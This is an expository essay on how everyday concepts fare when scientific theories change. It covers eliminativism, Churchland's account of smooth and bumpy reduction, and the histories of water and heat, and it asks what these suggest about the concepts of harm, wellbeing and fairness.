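# Everyday Concepts Kept or Dropped in Scientific Revolutions, and What They Suggest about Harm, Wellbeing and Fairness

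## The question and the terms it needs

When scientists replace one theory with a better one, they keep some of the old concepts and drop others. Mid-eighteenth-century chemists believed in water, which most of them thought was an element, and in phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. Chemists today still believe in water, though they no longer think it is an element, but they think phlogiston never existed.

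Philosophers have spent decades studying what separates such cases, often because they wanted to know whether the concepts of *belief* and *desire* will survive a complete science of the brain. The same question applies to the concepts people use to judge how a life or a society is going, such as harm, wellbeing and fairness. A deeper account of human beings might leave these concepts much as they are, or it might show that people have been badly wrong about what harm is, that "fairness" lumps together several unrelated things, or that one of these words refers to nothing. People use these concepts to write laws and run hospitals, and AI researchers ask what happens to a goal stated in these terms when the system pursuing it acquires a better model of the world.

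### A question from the philosophy of mind

The closest model for this question is a debate about the mind. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that everyday talk of beliefs, desires and fears amounts to a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. One of its rough laws is that a person who fears that something is so wants it not to be so. Another is that a person who hopes for something and then learns that it has happened is pleased. Like any theory, folk psychology could be false. Common sense once held, wrongly, that space has a preferred direction in which everything falls, and that a moving body left to itself promptly stops. Churchland saw no reason to assume that its views about the mind were more likely to be true.

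He then recast the old positions on mind and brain as predictions about how one theory will relate to another. Identity theorists expect neuroscience to reduce folk psychology smoothly, so that beliefs turn out to be brain states. Dualists expect no reduction, because they think folk psychology describes something nonphysical. Functionalists also expect no reduction, but because they think a belief is a role in an abstract organisation that different materials could realise. Eliminative materialists, including Churchland, expect a better theory to replace folk psychology, along with its beliefs.

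Most of this carries over from belief to harm, but the successor is harder to identify. Churchland could name the science that would replace belief, a completed neuroscience, even if nobody had it yet. It is less obvious which science would replace harm or fairness, since psychology, economics and evolutionary biology all bear on them.

### Terms

An ontology is the set of things and kinds of things that exist if a given theory, or a given agent's model of the world, is correct. For example, the ontology of medieval astronomy included crystal spheres, which modern astronomy has dropped.

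A folk concept is one that ordinary people use without special training, such as *fish*. A theoretical posit is something a theory introduces to explain what people observe, as physicists once introduced the luminiferous ether to give light waves a medium to travel in. If Churchland is right, *belief* is both. We can ask the question about harm without first showing that people hold a theory of harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, a concept can turn out to be empty simply because it sets requirements that nothing in the world comes close to meeting. For example, the concept of a cherub presumably belongs to no quasi-scientific theory, but that is no reason to think cherubs might exist.

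Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind it picks out. "Water" refers to the stuff in rivers and taps, and did so before anyone knew its composition. David Lewis proposed a way to tell when reference fails, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. We collect the platitudes people accept about, say, pain, and treat them as the description of a role. The word "pain" then refers to whatever fills that role, or more or less fills it, and refers to nothing if nothing comes close.

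A value concept is one that people use to evaluate as well as to describe. A doctor who says that a drug harmed a patient reports an effect and also counts it against the drug. This makes harm harder to define in terms of a deeper theory. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, sets two requirements for any definition of a value term in naturalistic language, meaning language that an empirical science could use. People must still be able to use the term to evaluate, and the term must also be able to figure in real explanations of what happens. A definition of light has to meet only the second requirement.

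### Light and demons

Early writers on eliminative materialism, the view that some or all everyday mental states do not exist, tended to claim both that sensations are brain processes and that there are no sensations, only brain processes. In 1972 William Lycan and George Pappas argued that these claims are inconsistent, since anyone who identifies sensations with brain processes accepts that sensations exist. In 1974 Steven Savitt distinguished two kinds of theory change. A change is ontologically conservative if the things the old theory described have a place in the new one, even after a good deal of correction, and ontologically radical if they do not.

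Light is a conservative case. Physicists gave up much of what their predecessors had believed about light as they came to understand it as a form of electromagnetic radiation, but they still held that light exists. Demons are a contrasting case. People once explained certain kinds of strange behaviour by demonic possession, and doctors now explain it by schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome and other disorders. Nothing in the medical explanations is enough like a malevolent spirit with supernatural powers for anyone to identify it with demons.

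People were wrong about both light and demons, but light exists and demons do not, so the falsity of a theory is not enough to show that the things it describes don't exist. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, summarise the eliminativist's argument about beliefs as follows: beliefs are posits of a folk theory, the theory is radically false, and hence there are no beliefs. That last step needs further support, as an earlier paper co-written by Stich helps to show. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, pointed out that Ptolemy was very wrong about what planets are and about the laws of their motion, yet it would be "something of a joke" to say that Copernicus and Galileo had shown his planets not to exist.

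Railton offers a parallel for value concepts. He borrows from Hume a clear-headed knave, who thinks that moralists have surrounded justice with myths, such as that justice is its own reward or that anyone who sees what is just will automatically have a reason to do it. The knave does not infer that justice is a fiction, because moralists have also told myths about wealth and power (the rich are never truly happy, the powerful always come to grief), and he has no doubt that wealth and power exist.

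Losing a word is a different matter again. Doctors no longer diagnose consumption, but the disease is still there under the name of tuberculosis.

Some philosophers have doubted that the contrast between keeping a concept and dropping it matters much. Quine asked in 1960 whether physicalism repudiates mental objects or offers a theory of them, and answered that there is no real difference. Rorty thought that when people call one change of theory an elimination and another a reduction, they are mostly reporting how the change strikes them, and that one could in principle deny that there are tables. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, argues that these writers understood the distinction and disputed its importance, contrary to a common account on which they confused the two kinds of change.

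That may be right as history, and in physics the relaxed attitude is often harmless. A physicist can say that heat is molecular motion, or that there is no heat but only molecular motion, and do the same experiments either way. It is harder to be relaxed about value concepts. Someone who learns what harm consists in still has a reason to avoid causing it, but someone who becomes convinced that there is no such thing as harm seems to have lost that reason, or at least to need another one.

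### Five outcomes

Two classes are too coarse for the historical record, which contains at least five outcomes.

In retention, people keep the concept and identify its object with something in the new theory, as they identified sound with wave motion in a medium. In revision, they keep the concept but give up important beliefs about its object. Astronomers, for example, kept the concept of a planet but gave up the belief that planets circle the earth. There is no sharp line between retention and revision, because nearly every retention involves some correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes complete reduction and complete elimination as the ends of a continuum, with many cases of partial reworking in between.

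Fragmentation is the discovery that one concept covers several different kinds. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that emotion is such a concept. It covers quick automatic responses with an evolutionary basis, such as fear; states that depend much more on what a person is thinking, such as jealousy or shame; and states that are largely products of a culture. Griffiths thought that very different mechanisms produced these and that psychologists should stop grouping them together. His critics reply that a concept can cover several kinds and still be useful, since otherwise psychology would have to give up memory and inference as well.

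Weeds are real plants, but no botanist could work out which plants are weeds by studying plants alone, because that depends on what gardeners and farmers want to grow. A category is purpose-relative if its members are real things but human interests determine which things belong to it. People can sensibly keep using such a category for as long as they have those interests.

Elimination is the verdict that a concept picks out nothing real. Demons are the example already given.

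Writers often describe Griffiths and others who want to break up a category as eliminativists. Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, objects that they propose only "category dissolution". A particular fit of anger would still be real if psychologists stopped using the category of emotion, whereas no demon ever existed. Ramsey finds it ironic that people who object to grouping different things under one label have done so with "eliminativism". Tümkaya disagrees with the separation, arguing that eliminative materialism was always mainly a method for revising or retiring concepts under pressure from science, and that breaking up a category is one way to apply it. Ramsey's usage is safer for harm and fairness. If fairness turned out to be several things, the word would still refer to something, though people would have to say which of those things they meant.

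Churchland's list of predictions includes a possibility that these five leave out, which is that a concept survives because the deeper theory never manages to explain what the concept refers to. Dualists expect this for the mind, and nonnaturalists in ethics, who take moral facts to be facts of their own special kind, expect something like this for value. A history of replaced theories is a poor place to look for examples, since it consists of cases in which the newer theory did explain what the older concept referred to.

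Railton thinks a deeper theory can reach value, and his account of a person's good suggests what the conservative end of the range would look like. He imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk, but who is dehydrated and would be made worse by milk. If Lonnie had complete knowledge of himself and his situation, and no faults in his reasoning, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Railton holds that the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances that explain this give him an objective interest in clear fluids, and that something is good for a person if it satisfies one of their objective interests.

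If the account is right, a person's good is made up of natural facts and is still real. Railton compares it with valence, an atom's capacity to combine with others. Physicists explained valence in terms of atomic structure, and this gave nobody a reason to doubt that valence exists. He calls his definitions "reforming" and accepts that they will not fit every intuition about what is good or right, which puts his proposal somewhere between retention and revision. He also concedes that a reader can still ask whether what satisfies an objective interest is really good for the person, and that no definition can settle such a question by proof.

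### The argument from past cases

Philosophers have argued from the historical record before, in a simpler way. Paul Churchland observed that folk physics, folk biology and other folk theories had turned out to be radically mistaken, and inferred that folk psychology probably would too. That is an argument about whether a theory is true. Since a false theory can still be about real things, an argument about what will become of a concept needs more steps:

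1. In past changes of theory, the concepts involved met one or another of the five outcomes.
2. Certain features of the concepts explain which outcome each of them met.
3. Harm, wellbeing and fairness each have, or lack, those features.
4. So harm, wellbeing and fairness will probably meet the outcomes that match their features.

The evidence has to bear on the first three steps, the premises. Premise 1 requires histories of particular concepts and some agreement about how to classify what happened to them. The "probably" in the conclusion also depends on these histories, because it matters whether the concepts philosophers like to discuss are typical of concepts in general.

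Premise 2 requires more than a list of cases. It needs features that an observer could have identified without knowing the outcome, and evidence that they go with the outcome in case after case. In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues found nothing in the philosophy of science close to a general account of when a change of theory justifies eliminating the old theory's posits. They instead asked whether the new posits seem "deeply and fundamentally different" from the old ones, and conceded that this was a judgment call. Philosophers made that call very differently. Lycan was willing to give up large parts of the everyday theory of belief and say that he was still talking about belief, while Feyerabend was ready to suspect a radical change where the theories differed only a little. Stich later came to doubt that anyone could find principled criteria.

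Premise 3 is about the value concepts, so chemistry can't settle it. To settle it, we have to look closely at what people require of something before they call it harm or fairness, and at what researchers have found that meets those requirements. The answer may differ for harm, wellbeing and fairness.

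## Smooth and bumpy reduction between theories

Premise 2 needs a feature that sorts concepts before anyone knows whether they will be kept or dropped. Paul Churchland's candidate is how closely the old theory's principles correspond to something in the new one. If the correspondence is close, the reduction is smooth, and people can say that the old theory's objects existed all along under another description. If it is poor, the reduction is bumpy, and people may have to revise those objects or give them up. Churchland developed this scale while trying to repair an older, stricter account.

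### Nagel's model

The philosopher Ernest Nagel held, most fully in 1961, that a new theory reduces an old one when the old theory's laws follow logically from the new theory's laws plus some auxiliary assumptions. Often the old theory contains words that the new one lacks, such as "temperature", which appears in thermodynamics but not in the mechanics of molecules. The deduction then also needs bridge laws, statements that connect the old words with the new ones. Palacios explains in *Intertheory Relations in Physics* that this model's great advantage is that deduction preserves truth. Anyone who accepts the new theory, the bridge laws and the assumptions must also accept the old theory, and can see why it worked.

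But most old theories are false, and a valid deduction of something false must have a false premise. According to Galileo's law, a body falling near the ground accelerates at a constant rate, whereas in Newton's theory its acceleration grows as it nears the centre of the earth. The difference is only about three parts in a million for a stone dropped from ten metres, but the two theories contradict each other, so Newton's cannot entail Galileo's.

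Nagel replied in 1970 that the auxiliary assumptions in a reduction can include approximations. If we assume that the distance a body falls is negligible compared with the earth's radius, Galileo's law follows from Newton's theory. The false premise is this assumption, so Newton's theory can still be true.

Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, accepted that this handles many cases, but not those in which the old theory's objects don't exist. Some physicists once believed in caloric, a fluid that supposedly made bodies hot. A bridge law equating the pressure of this fluid with the mean energy of molecules would be false, even as an approximation, because the fluid doesn't exist.

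### Churchland's repair

Churchland therefore gave up the idea that the old theory is what we deduce. On his model, a reduction goes like this:

1. We take the new theory and add limiting assumptions, such as that the bodies in question move slowly.
2. From these we deduce a set of laws, still entirely in the new theory's vocabulary. Churchland calls this set an image of the old theory.
3. We set the image beside the old theory and pair off their terms. If the old theory has a law that all J are K, and the image has a law that all A are B, we pair A with J and B with K.
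4. We judge how good the likeness is.

The pairs take the place of Nagel's bridge laws. They only specify which words to swap to get from the image to the old law. They play no part in the deduction, and pairing A with J does not imply that they are the same thing. So a reduction can succeed even if there are no Js. A successful reduction shows that the new theory can take over the old one's explanations and predictions without much loss.

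Claims of identity need more than this. In Churchland's view, we may say that light *is* electromagnetic radiation only because the reduction of optics was comparatively smooth. A reduction is smooth when the limiting assumptions are not wildly false and all or most of the old theory's principles have close counterparts in the image. We find that the theories match, and then accept the identity because it explains the match.

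He also gives conditions for reducing a single property. A property F, which belongs to the old theory, reduces to a property G, which belongs to the new one, just in case:

- the new theory reduces the old theory;
- the pairing of terms matches "F" with "G"; and
- the reduction is smooth enough to sustain the old theory's ontology, and with it the claim that F is G.

Less formally, G must do everything F does under the old laws, though it may do more. Smoothness matters far more than the other two conditions, since even a property of a non-existent fluid could meet those.

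### Temperature in a gas

The reduction of temperature is the usual example, and Paul and Patricia Churchland, in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, use it to show what a good match looks like. One principle of the old theory, classical thermodynamics, is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the temperature in kelvins, and R a constant.

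The new theory is Newton's mechanics, applied to molecules. Suppose that N molecules of mass m are bouncing around in a cubical box with sides of length L. A molecule that approaches a wall at speed u rebounds at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mu. It comes back to that wall every 2L/u seconds, so its average push on the wall is 2mu divided by 2L/u, which is mu²/L. We add up the pushes of all N molecules and divide by the area of the wall, L², to get the pressure. Since L³ is the volume, PV equals Nm times the average of u². But u is only the part of a molecule's velocity that points at the wall. No direction is special, so the average of u² is a third of the average of v², where v is the molecule's full speed. That gives:

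PV = (N/3) × m × (average of v²) = (2N/3) × (mean kinetic energy of a molecule)

This is the image. It comes from mechanics and does not mention temperature.

Both laws have PV on the left. On the right, both have a factor for how much gas there is. What remains is T in one law and mean kinetic energy in the other. If we set the right-hand sides equal and solve, we get:

mean kinetic energy = (3/2) × (nR/N) × T = (3/2)kT

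The quantity nR/N is the same for every gas and equals Boltzmann's constant, k, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, the temperature of a very warm room, the mean kinetic energy of a molecule is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule with that much energy travels at a little over 500 metres per second.

The derivation treats molecules as points that take up no room, do not attract one another and lose no energy when they bounce. No real gas fits this description exactly, but air at ordinary pressures comes close. At very high pressures these limiting assumptions are badly wrong, but so is the ideal gas law. It is a good sign for the reduction that the assumptions and the old law fail in the same places.

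One matching equation would not be enough to show that temperature is mean kinetic energy, since unrelated laws can share a form. The Churchlands say there were many such matches, and that mean kinetic energy turned out to have all the causal properties the classical theory gave to temperature. But Lawrence Sklar argued in 1993 that different kinds of system realise temperature in different ways, which would mean that no single bridge law covers them all. According to Palacios, defenders of Nagel's model reply that this is no obstacle to reduction.

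### Belief and desire

Churchland expected nothing like this for the mind. In his 1981 paper he made three complaints about folk psychology. First, it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how a running fielder catches a ball. Second, it has stagnated, since we explain one another's behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did, and people have stopped applying it to the wind and the sea. Third, it is isolated. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience fit together into one account of human beings, and beliefs and desires so far have no place in it. Churchland concluded only that folk psychology was unlikely to map neatly onto neuroscience, and that we should take seriously the possibility of eliminating it.

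These complaints differ in strength. Folk psychology does not explain sleep, but Churchland conceded that such gaps do not yet show it to be false. Folk psychology's isolation is more relevant to whether neuroscience will contain an image of it.

Functionalists reply that a theory about one material, such as brain tissue, could not displace beliefs, since other materials could realise them too. Churchland answers with a story about alchemists, who held that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. Faced with modern chemistry, an alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, the tendency to shine, to melt when heated and so on, and that the details of atoms are therefore irrelevant. This defence would have rescued almost any bad theory. So functionalism cannot guarantee that beliefs will survive, though the story gives no independent reason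 to think that beliefs are like the alchemists' spirits.

Others, including Daniel Dennett, reply that folk psychology partly describes an ideal of rational thought, and that people's lapses do not refute an ideal. Churchland answers that the laws of folk psychology use logical relations between propositions in the same way that the gas law uses arithmetical relations between numbers, and nobody thinks the gas law is an ideal. We happen to value most, but not all, of the patterns that folk psychology describes. For example, people who badly want something and learn that they will not get it are usually shattered, and few of us would call that an ideal.

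A further reply is that folk psychology is less barren than Churchland thought. McCauley, in *Explanatory Pluralism And The Co-Evolution Of Theories In Science*, points out that social psychologists use notions of belief and desire as rich as the everyday ones, for instance in the theory of cognitive dissonance, and are gradually changing them. The Churchlands also became less confident, and by 1990 they saw "conflicting indications" about whether neuroscience would reduce psychology or eliminate parts of it.

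### Good fits and missing objects

If smoothness decides what survives, a theory about something that does not exist should reduce badly. But in his 1985 paper Churchland granted that caloric theory has a "moderately impressive" reduction in statistical thermodynamics. Five years later the Churchlands listed caloric beside phlogiston as something the newer theory lacked the resources to reconstruct. These judgments put the same case in two quite different places on the scale of smoothness, even though Churchland invented the scale. If the 1985 judgment is right, a fairly good fit is compatible with elimination.

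Newton's mechanics raises a different difficulty. In Newton's theory, speeds add, so a ball thrown forward at 30 metres per second from a train moving at 30 metres per second travels at 60. Special relativity gives a figure lower by only about one part in a hundred trillion. The gap becomes large only at very high speeds (two speeds of half the speed of light add up to the speed of light for Newton, but to four fifths of it for Einstein). Yet Churchland denies that Newtonian mass is the same thing as relativistic mass, even at low speeds. Newton took mass to be a property of the body itself, whereas on the Churchlands' reading of relativity a body has a mass only relative to a frame of reference. So smoothness must depend on similarity between kinds of property as well as between numbers, and Churchland has no rule for weighing one against the other.

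Endicott (1998), in *Collapse of the New Wave*, reports a similar worry from Jerry Fodor, that whether a true theory can reduce a false one on Churchland's model depends on unstated constraints on how to pair terms. Endicott mainly objects that the repair turns back into Nagel's model. If temperature is mean kinetic energy, then whatever has one has the other, which is a bridge law. In very bumpy cases, Nagel's followers would have said that the new theory replaces the old one rather than reducing it. Endicott compares calling this a bumpy reduction to calling a divorce a bumpy marriage. He credits Kenneth Schaffner with proposing, in 1967, to deduce a corrected version of the old theory.

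Much of this is a dispute about what to call things and who thought of them first. Endicott's remarks on how theories develop are more worrying for prediction. Geneticists arrived at the concept of a cistron, a stretch of DNA that does the job of a gene, partly by looking for a structure that could play the part of Mendel's gene, and not from molecular chemistry alone. A smooth fit can therefore result partly from scientists' efforts to find a place for the old concept, and someone who had measured the fit before those efforts began would have found a rougher one.

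### Rivals and neighbours

McCauley (1986), in *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, thinks that Churchland's single scale runs together two different relations. A theory can succeed another at the same level of analysis, as relativity succeeded Newton's mechanics. Or two theories can describe the same things at different levels at the same time, as thermodynamics and statistical mechanics do. A poor match has opposite consequences in the two situations:

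| | Close match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|
| Successive theories at one level | The new theory corrects the old one, which stays useful for calculation | The new theory eliminates the old one and its objects |
| Theories at different levels | Each theory constrains the other, and the lower one can do some of the higher one's work | Both theories survive and explain different aspects of the same things |

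Successive theories at one level compete, since they give incompatible accounts of the same phenomena, while theories at different levels can coexist. If the lower-level theory matches the higher-level one badly, we need the higher-level theory even more, because it is then the only practical way to handle the regularities it describes. McCauley found no precedent in the history of science for a theory at one level eliminating a theory at another. He thought cognitive psychology might eliminate common-sense psychology, but those two work at the same level.

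This is probably the most useful objection to Churchland, but it has weaknesses. In his later paper, McCauley limited the claim to large-scale eliminations and to higher-level sciences mature enough to have their own journals, university departments and funding. He also admitted that levels are hard to tell apart early in a science's history. Folk theories have no departments, so the limited claim does not cover them. The objection may also be circular. Demons and neurological disorders seem to belong to very different levels, but doctors stopped explaining behaviour by the first and started explaining it by the second. We could say that the two explanations were at the same level because they competed to explain the same behaviour, but then we would be using the competition to assign the level, and the level could not explain why one replaced the other.

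Robertson and Wilson (2023), in *Theoretical Relicts*, draw much the same distinction as McCauley but allow a case to move from one side to the other. We can restrict an old theory to the circumstances in which it worked and reinterpret it as a coarser description of what the new theory describes in detail. Newton's mechanics then becomes a true theory about slow-moving bodies. They recommend doing this, and keeping the old theory's objects, only if the old theory still gives the best explanation of something we have independent reason to care about. For example, Newton's mechanics explains why a ball missed the goal better than special relativity does. Phlogiston fails this test because, although Robertson and Wilson accept that chemists can recover some of the structure of phlogiston theory from the modern theory of oxidation, they know of nothing that phlogiston now explains best. Their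 test deals with the cases in which an old theory fits the new one but its objects are missing. However, it requires another judgment call, since they leave open what makes one explanation better than another.

### What there is to match in harm and fairness

Physics does not compete with our concepts of harm and fairness. A physicist who had tracked every particle in a hospital would not have a rival account of which patients the doctors had harmed. So if McCauley is right, we should not be alarmed if nothing in neuroscience or evolutionary biology corresponds closely to harm. A rival account of the same subject, such as a better account of what is bad for people, would be a more serious threat.

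We cannot deduce "this is harmful" from a biological description, but that does not count against the concept of harm either. Churchland notes that we cannot deduce "the hearth is warm" from molecular theory, because the word "warm" is not in that theory's vocabulary, and he still thinks that physics reduces warmth.

Harm is harder to place on Churchland's scale, because the scale compares laws and it is not obvious that there are any laws about harm. People resent those who they think have harmed them, but that is a generalisation about a belief, and a belief can have effects even when it is false. People who thought they were possessed were often terrified, although there were no demons. Churchland's test needs generalisations in which harm itself has effects. Railton's account of a person's good might supply some. His dehydrated traveller gets worse if he drinks milk, and physiologists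 can explain why. There may be many regularities like this for bodily harm, and some of them may reduce quite smoothly.

We also hold that the harm an action would do is a reason not to do it, and that people who harm others may owe them something. These principles do not predict anything, so a deeper theory has no predictions of theirs to recover. Fairness seems to consist mostly of principles of this kind, such as the principle that officials should treat like cases alike. If officials never did so, they would be unfair, but that would not make the principle false. Churchland's answer to Dennett does not work for such principles. He could say that the laws of folk psychology are true or false whether or not we value the patterns they describe. But removing the "should" from the principle about officials leaves a claim about how they behave, which is often false and was never what anyone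 meant by fairness.

Fairness could still be dropped. The alchemist's defence also put his spirits beyond the reach of chemistry, but that was no evidence that they existed.

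## Water, heat and life: concepts that survived

A fairly good fit between an old theory and a new one does not guarantee that the old theory's objects survive. Water, heat and life did survive, but people gave up much of what they once believed about them, and all three concepts changed.

### Water, from element to compound

Many chemists before the 1780s thought that water was an element and that it was liquid by nature. Needham (2000), in *What is water?*, reports that around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black thought of melting as a chemical reaction in which ice combined with caloric to produce a different substance, water. Chemists today count ice, liquid water and steam as one substance.

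Lavoisier proposed that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, since exploding the two gases together leaves water. Chang (2012), in *Water*, shows that this evidence was weaker than it now seems, because the result also fit the view that water is an element. Priestley and Cavendish, who had taught Lavoisier how to make the gases, came to regard hydrogen as water with too much phlogiston and oxygen as water with too little. On their account, the excess and the deficit cancelled out in the explosion, leaving ordinary water.

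The invention of the battery in 1800 allowed chemists to pass a current through water and collect the two gases, which looked like proof that Lavoisier was right. However, the gases bubbled up at separate electrodes, and nobody could explain why the two parts of one molecule appeared so far apart. Johann Ritter argued that the current was making the gases, by combining water with negative electricity at one electrode and with positive electricity at the other. Chang thinks chemists had no convincing answer until Svante Arrhenius proposed, almost a century later, that water already contains separate ions.

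Chemists who accepted that water was a compound then disagreed about its formula. They knew that one gram of hydrogen combines with eight of oxygen. If a water molecule contains one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, but if it contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the oxygen atom weighs sixteen times as much. So chemists couldn't work out either the formula or the relative weights of the atoms without already knowing the other. In 1808 Dalton chose HO because it was the simplest formula. Avogadro soon argued for H2O, but he had to assume that the atoms in hydrogen and oxygen gas are joined in pairs, which most chemists thought arbitrary. Chemists didn't agree on H2O until the 1860s.

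The chemists in these disputes were experimenting on the same substances. Priestley and Lavoisier agreed that the droplets that formed in a vessel were water, but disagreed about what had happened when they formed. Chang believes that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early and could reasonably have kept both systems going. Even if he is right, the concept of water was never at risk, because both phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's theory used it.

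### Twin Earth

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam proposed an explanation of how a word can keep referring to the same substance while beliefs about the substance change. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes and taps contain a clear, drinkable liquid that nobody could tell from water without a laboratory. Its chemical makeup, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ, is quite different from H2O. He held that this liquid is not water, and that a visitor from Earth who called it water would be mistaken.

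Kauppinen (2021), in *Reflection on the Twin Earth thought experiment by Hilary Putnam*, introduces Putnam's view of reference with the Finnish word "vesi". Someone who learns that vesi is the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes knows, in one sense, what the word means. But if Putnam is right, what the word refers to also depends on which samples its speakers have dealt with and what those samples are made of. On this view, people in 1750 could refer to H2O while believing that water was an element. Philosophers developed this idea into causal theories of reference.

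The argument also depends on two assumptions that are open to doubt. The first is that chemists can identify an underlying structure that all water shares. The second is that ordinary speakers care more about that structure than about the liquid's appearance and uses.

### What "water is H2O" leaves out

Needham points out that a single H2O molecule is not water. It can't quench thirst and has no temperature. A glass of pure water also contains ions, such as positive hydrogen and negative hydroxyl, and clusters of molecules held together by hydrogen bonds. The proportions change with the conditions. In a solution of caustic soda, some hydroxyl ions come from the water and some from the soda, and the two can't be told apart.

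Needham argues that what unites all this variety is how water behaves in bulk. A rule discovered by the physicist Willard Gibbs gives the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary independently while a system stays in equilibrium:

number of free conditions = c − f + 2

Here c is the number of substances and f is the number of phases, such as solid, liquid and gas. For ice, liquid water and vapour together, this gives 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, so the three can coexist in equilibrium only at one temperature, 0.01 °C, and one pressure, about 0.6 per cent of normal atmospheric pressure. If a sample's three phases coexisted over a range of temperatures, a chemist could tell that it contained more than one substance without knowing anything about molecules.

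Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen, in place of ordinary hydrogen. Mixing it with ordinary water raises the entropy, as mixing two different substances does. By that test, they are different substances, and natural water, which contains a little heavy water, is a mixture.

Needham also thinks it very implausible that a liquid could share all of water's systematic bulk behaviour yet have a radically different microstructure. If he is right, Putnam's XYZ could not exist as described. Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, concedes that water is so complicated at the molecular level that "water is H2O" seems false on some readings, but still argues that microstructure makes a substance what it is. Some philosophers cite water as a model of successful reduction, but nobody has ever given a complete one, which Polger treats as common ground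 in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*.

Impurities raise a different problem, since many liquids that nobody calls water are mostly H2O. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Barbara Malt, participants estimated that tea was 91 per cent H2O and salt water only 83 per cent. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated this in Italy with about 23 people in each group. Chemists estimated that kinds of water were on average 96 per cent H2O and that similar liquids, such as tea, were on average 68 per cent. Laypeople's estimates were 69 and 51 per cent. Some philosophers reply that tea is water, and that we call it something else only because the more specific word is more informative. But laypeople's ratings of how typical each kind of water is were unrelated to the H2O estimates. They closely matched ratings of how central that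 kind of water is to human life (a correlation of 0.87).

### Two criteria for water

In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested whether ordinary people share Putnam's verdict. They suspected that people have two criteria for a substance such as water, one based on its surface features and the other on its deeper causal properties, and that these conflict in the Twin Earth case.

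In the first of four studies they recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed both comprehension checks. Each participant read about a Twin Earth version of water, gold or tigers. Some read about a thing that looked and behaved like the familiar kind but had a different inner nature, and others about a thing that differed in both respects. They then chose between saying that it was a member of the kind, that it was not, and that there was a sense in which it was but ultimately also a sense in which it was not. When the appearance matched, they answered as follows:

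| | Yes in one sense, no in another | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

When the appearance differed as well, between 69 and 81 per cent simply said no.

Some people might have chosen the long, hedged answer just to be cautious. In the second study, 182 people therefore rated its two halves separately, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the appearance matched, their average rating was 4.73 for the claim that there was a sense in which the thing belonged to the kind, and 4.39 for the claim that there was a sense in which it did not. Both averages are slightly but significantly above the midpoint of 4.

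The third study, with 456 people, added a context. Some participants read that a university had to supply its students with water for a practical science test, and others read that a town had banned unapproved home pools of water. The gold and tiger versions had similar rules. People were more willing to count the Twin Earth liquid as water under the town's rule than under the university's. The fourth study replaced Twin Earth with salmon that a laboratory had genetically modified to grow faster. Both 150 people online and 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale, were more willing to call the fish salmon at a farmers' market than in a science laboratory.

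Later evidence is mixed. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) describes an experiment with 600 participants and three sets of questions. The results did not support the two-criteria view and were consistent with people going by underlying nature alone. An earlier paper, *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), found in three experiments that people treat both appearance and underlying nature as central. So it is unsettled whether "water" has two senses, though appearance is not the only thing that counts on any of these accounts.

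Tobia and colleagues took the idea of two criteria from research on concepts that involve values. People say that a painter who only wants to make money is an artist in one sense, but that ultimately he is not truly one. The deeper criterion is an ideal for artists and a chemical structure for water. If people do think about water in this way, no chemical discovery could have threatened the whole concept, because the surface criterion would still have worked.

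### Heat, which became two things

Ancient and scholastic philosophers considered heat a real quality of bodies that anyone could feel. According to Buyse's *Heat*, the word now means hotness in everyday use, while in science it means either the part of a body's energy that changes with its temperature or the transfer of thermal energy from a hotter body to a colder one.

Thermometers date from the early seventeenth century, but according to Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, scientists did not clearly distinguish heat from temperature until the middle of the eighteenth century. Fenby credits the distinction mainly to Black. Before then, it was natural to assume that a hotter body contained more heat.

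Black, in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, used an experiment of Fahrenheit's to argue against this assumption. If we mix equal volumes of water at 100 °F and mercury at 150 °F, the mixture settles at 120 °F. It would settle at 125 °F if both needed the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. Instead, the mercury cools by 30 degrees while the water warms by only 20. Black reasoned that the water gains exactly the heat that the mercury loses, so the same quantity of heat must change the temperature of mercury more than that of water. The amount of matter couldn't explain the difference, because the mercury weighs more than thirteen times as much as the water. Others had already noticed that materials differ in this way, but Black's explanation was unusually clear.

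Melting ice made the difference between heat and temperature even clearer. Black hung two similar glass globes in a hall at 47 °F, one containing ice at 32 °F and the other an equal weight of water at 33 °F. The water reached 40 °F in half an hour. The ice took ten and a half hours to melt and reach the same temperature. Black assumed that heat entered both globes at about the same rate, enough to warm the water by 7 degrees every half hour. Over 21 half hours, the ice had taken in enough heat to warm that weight of water by 21 × 7 = 147 degrees, but the thermometer had risen by only 8. The remaining 139 degrees' worth of heat had melted the ice. Black called this latent heat. The modern figure is about 144.

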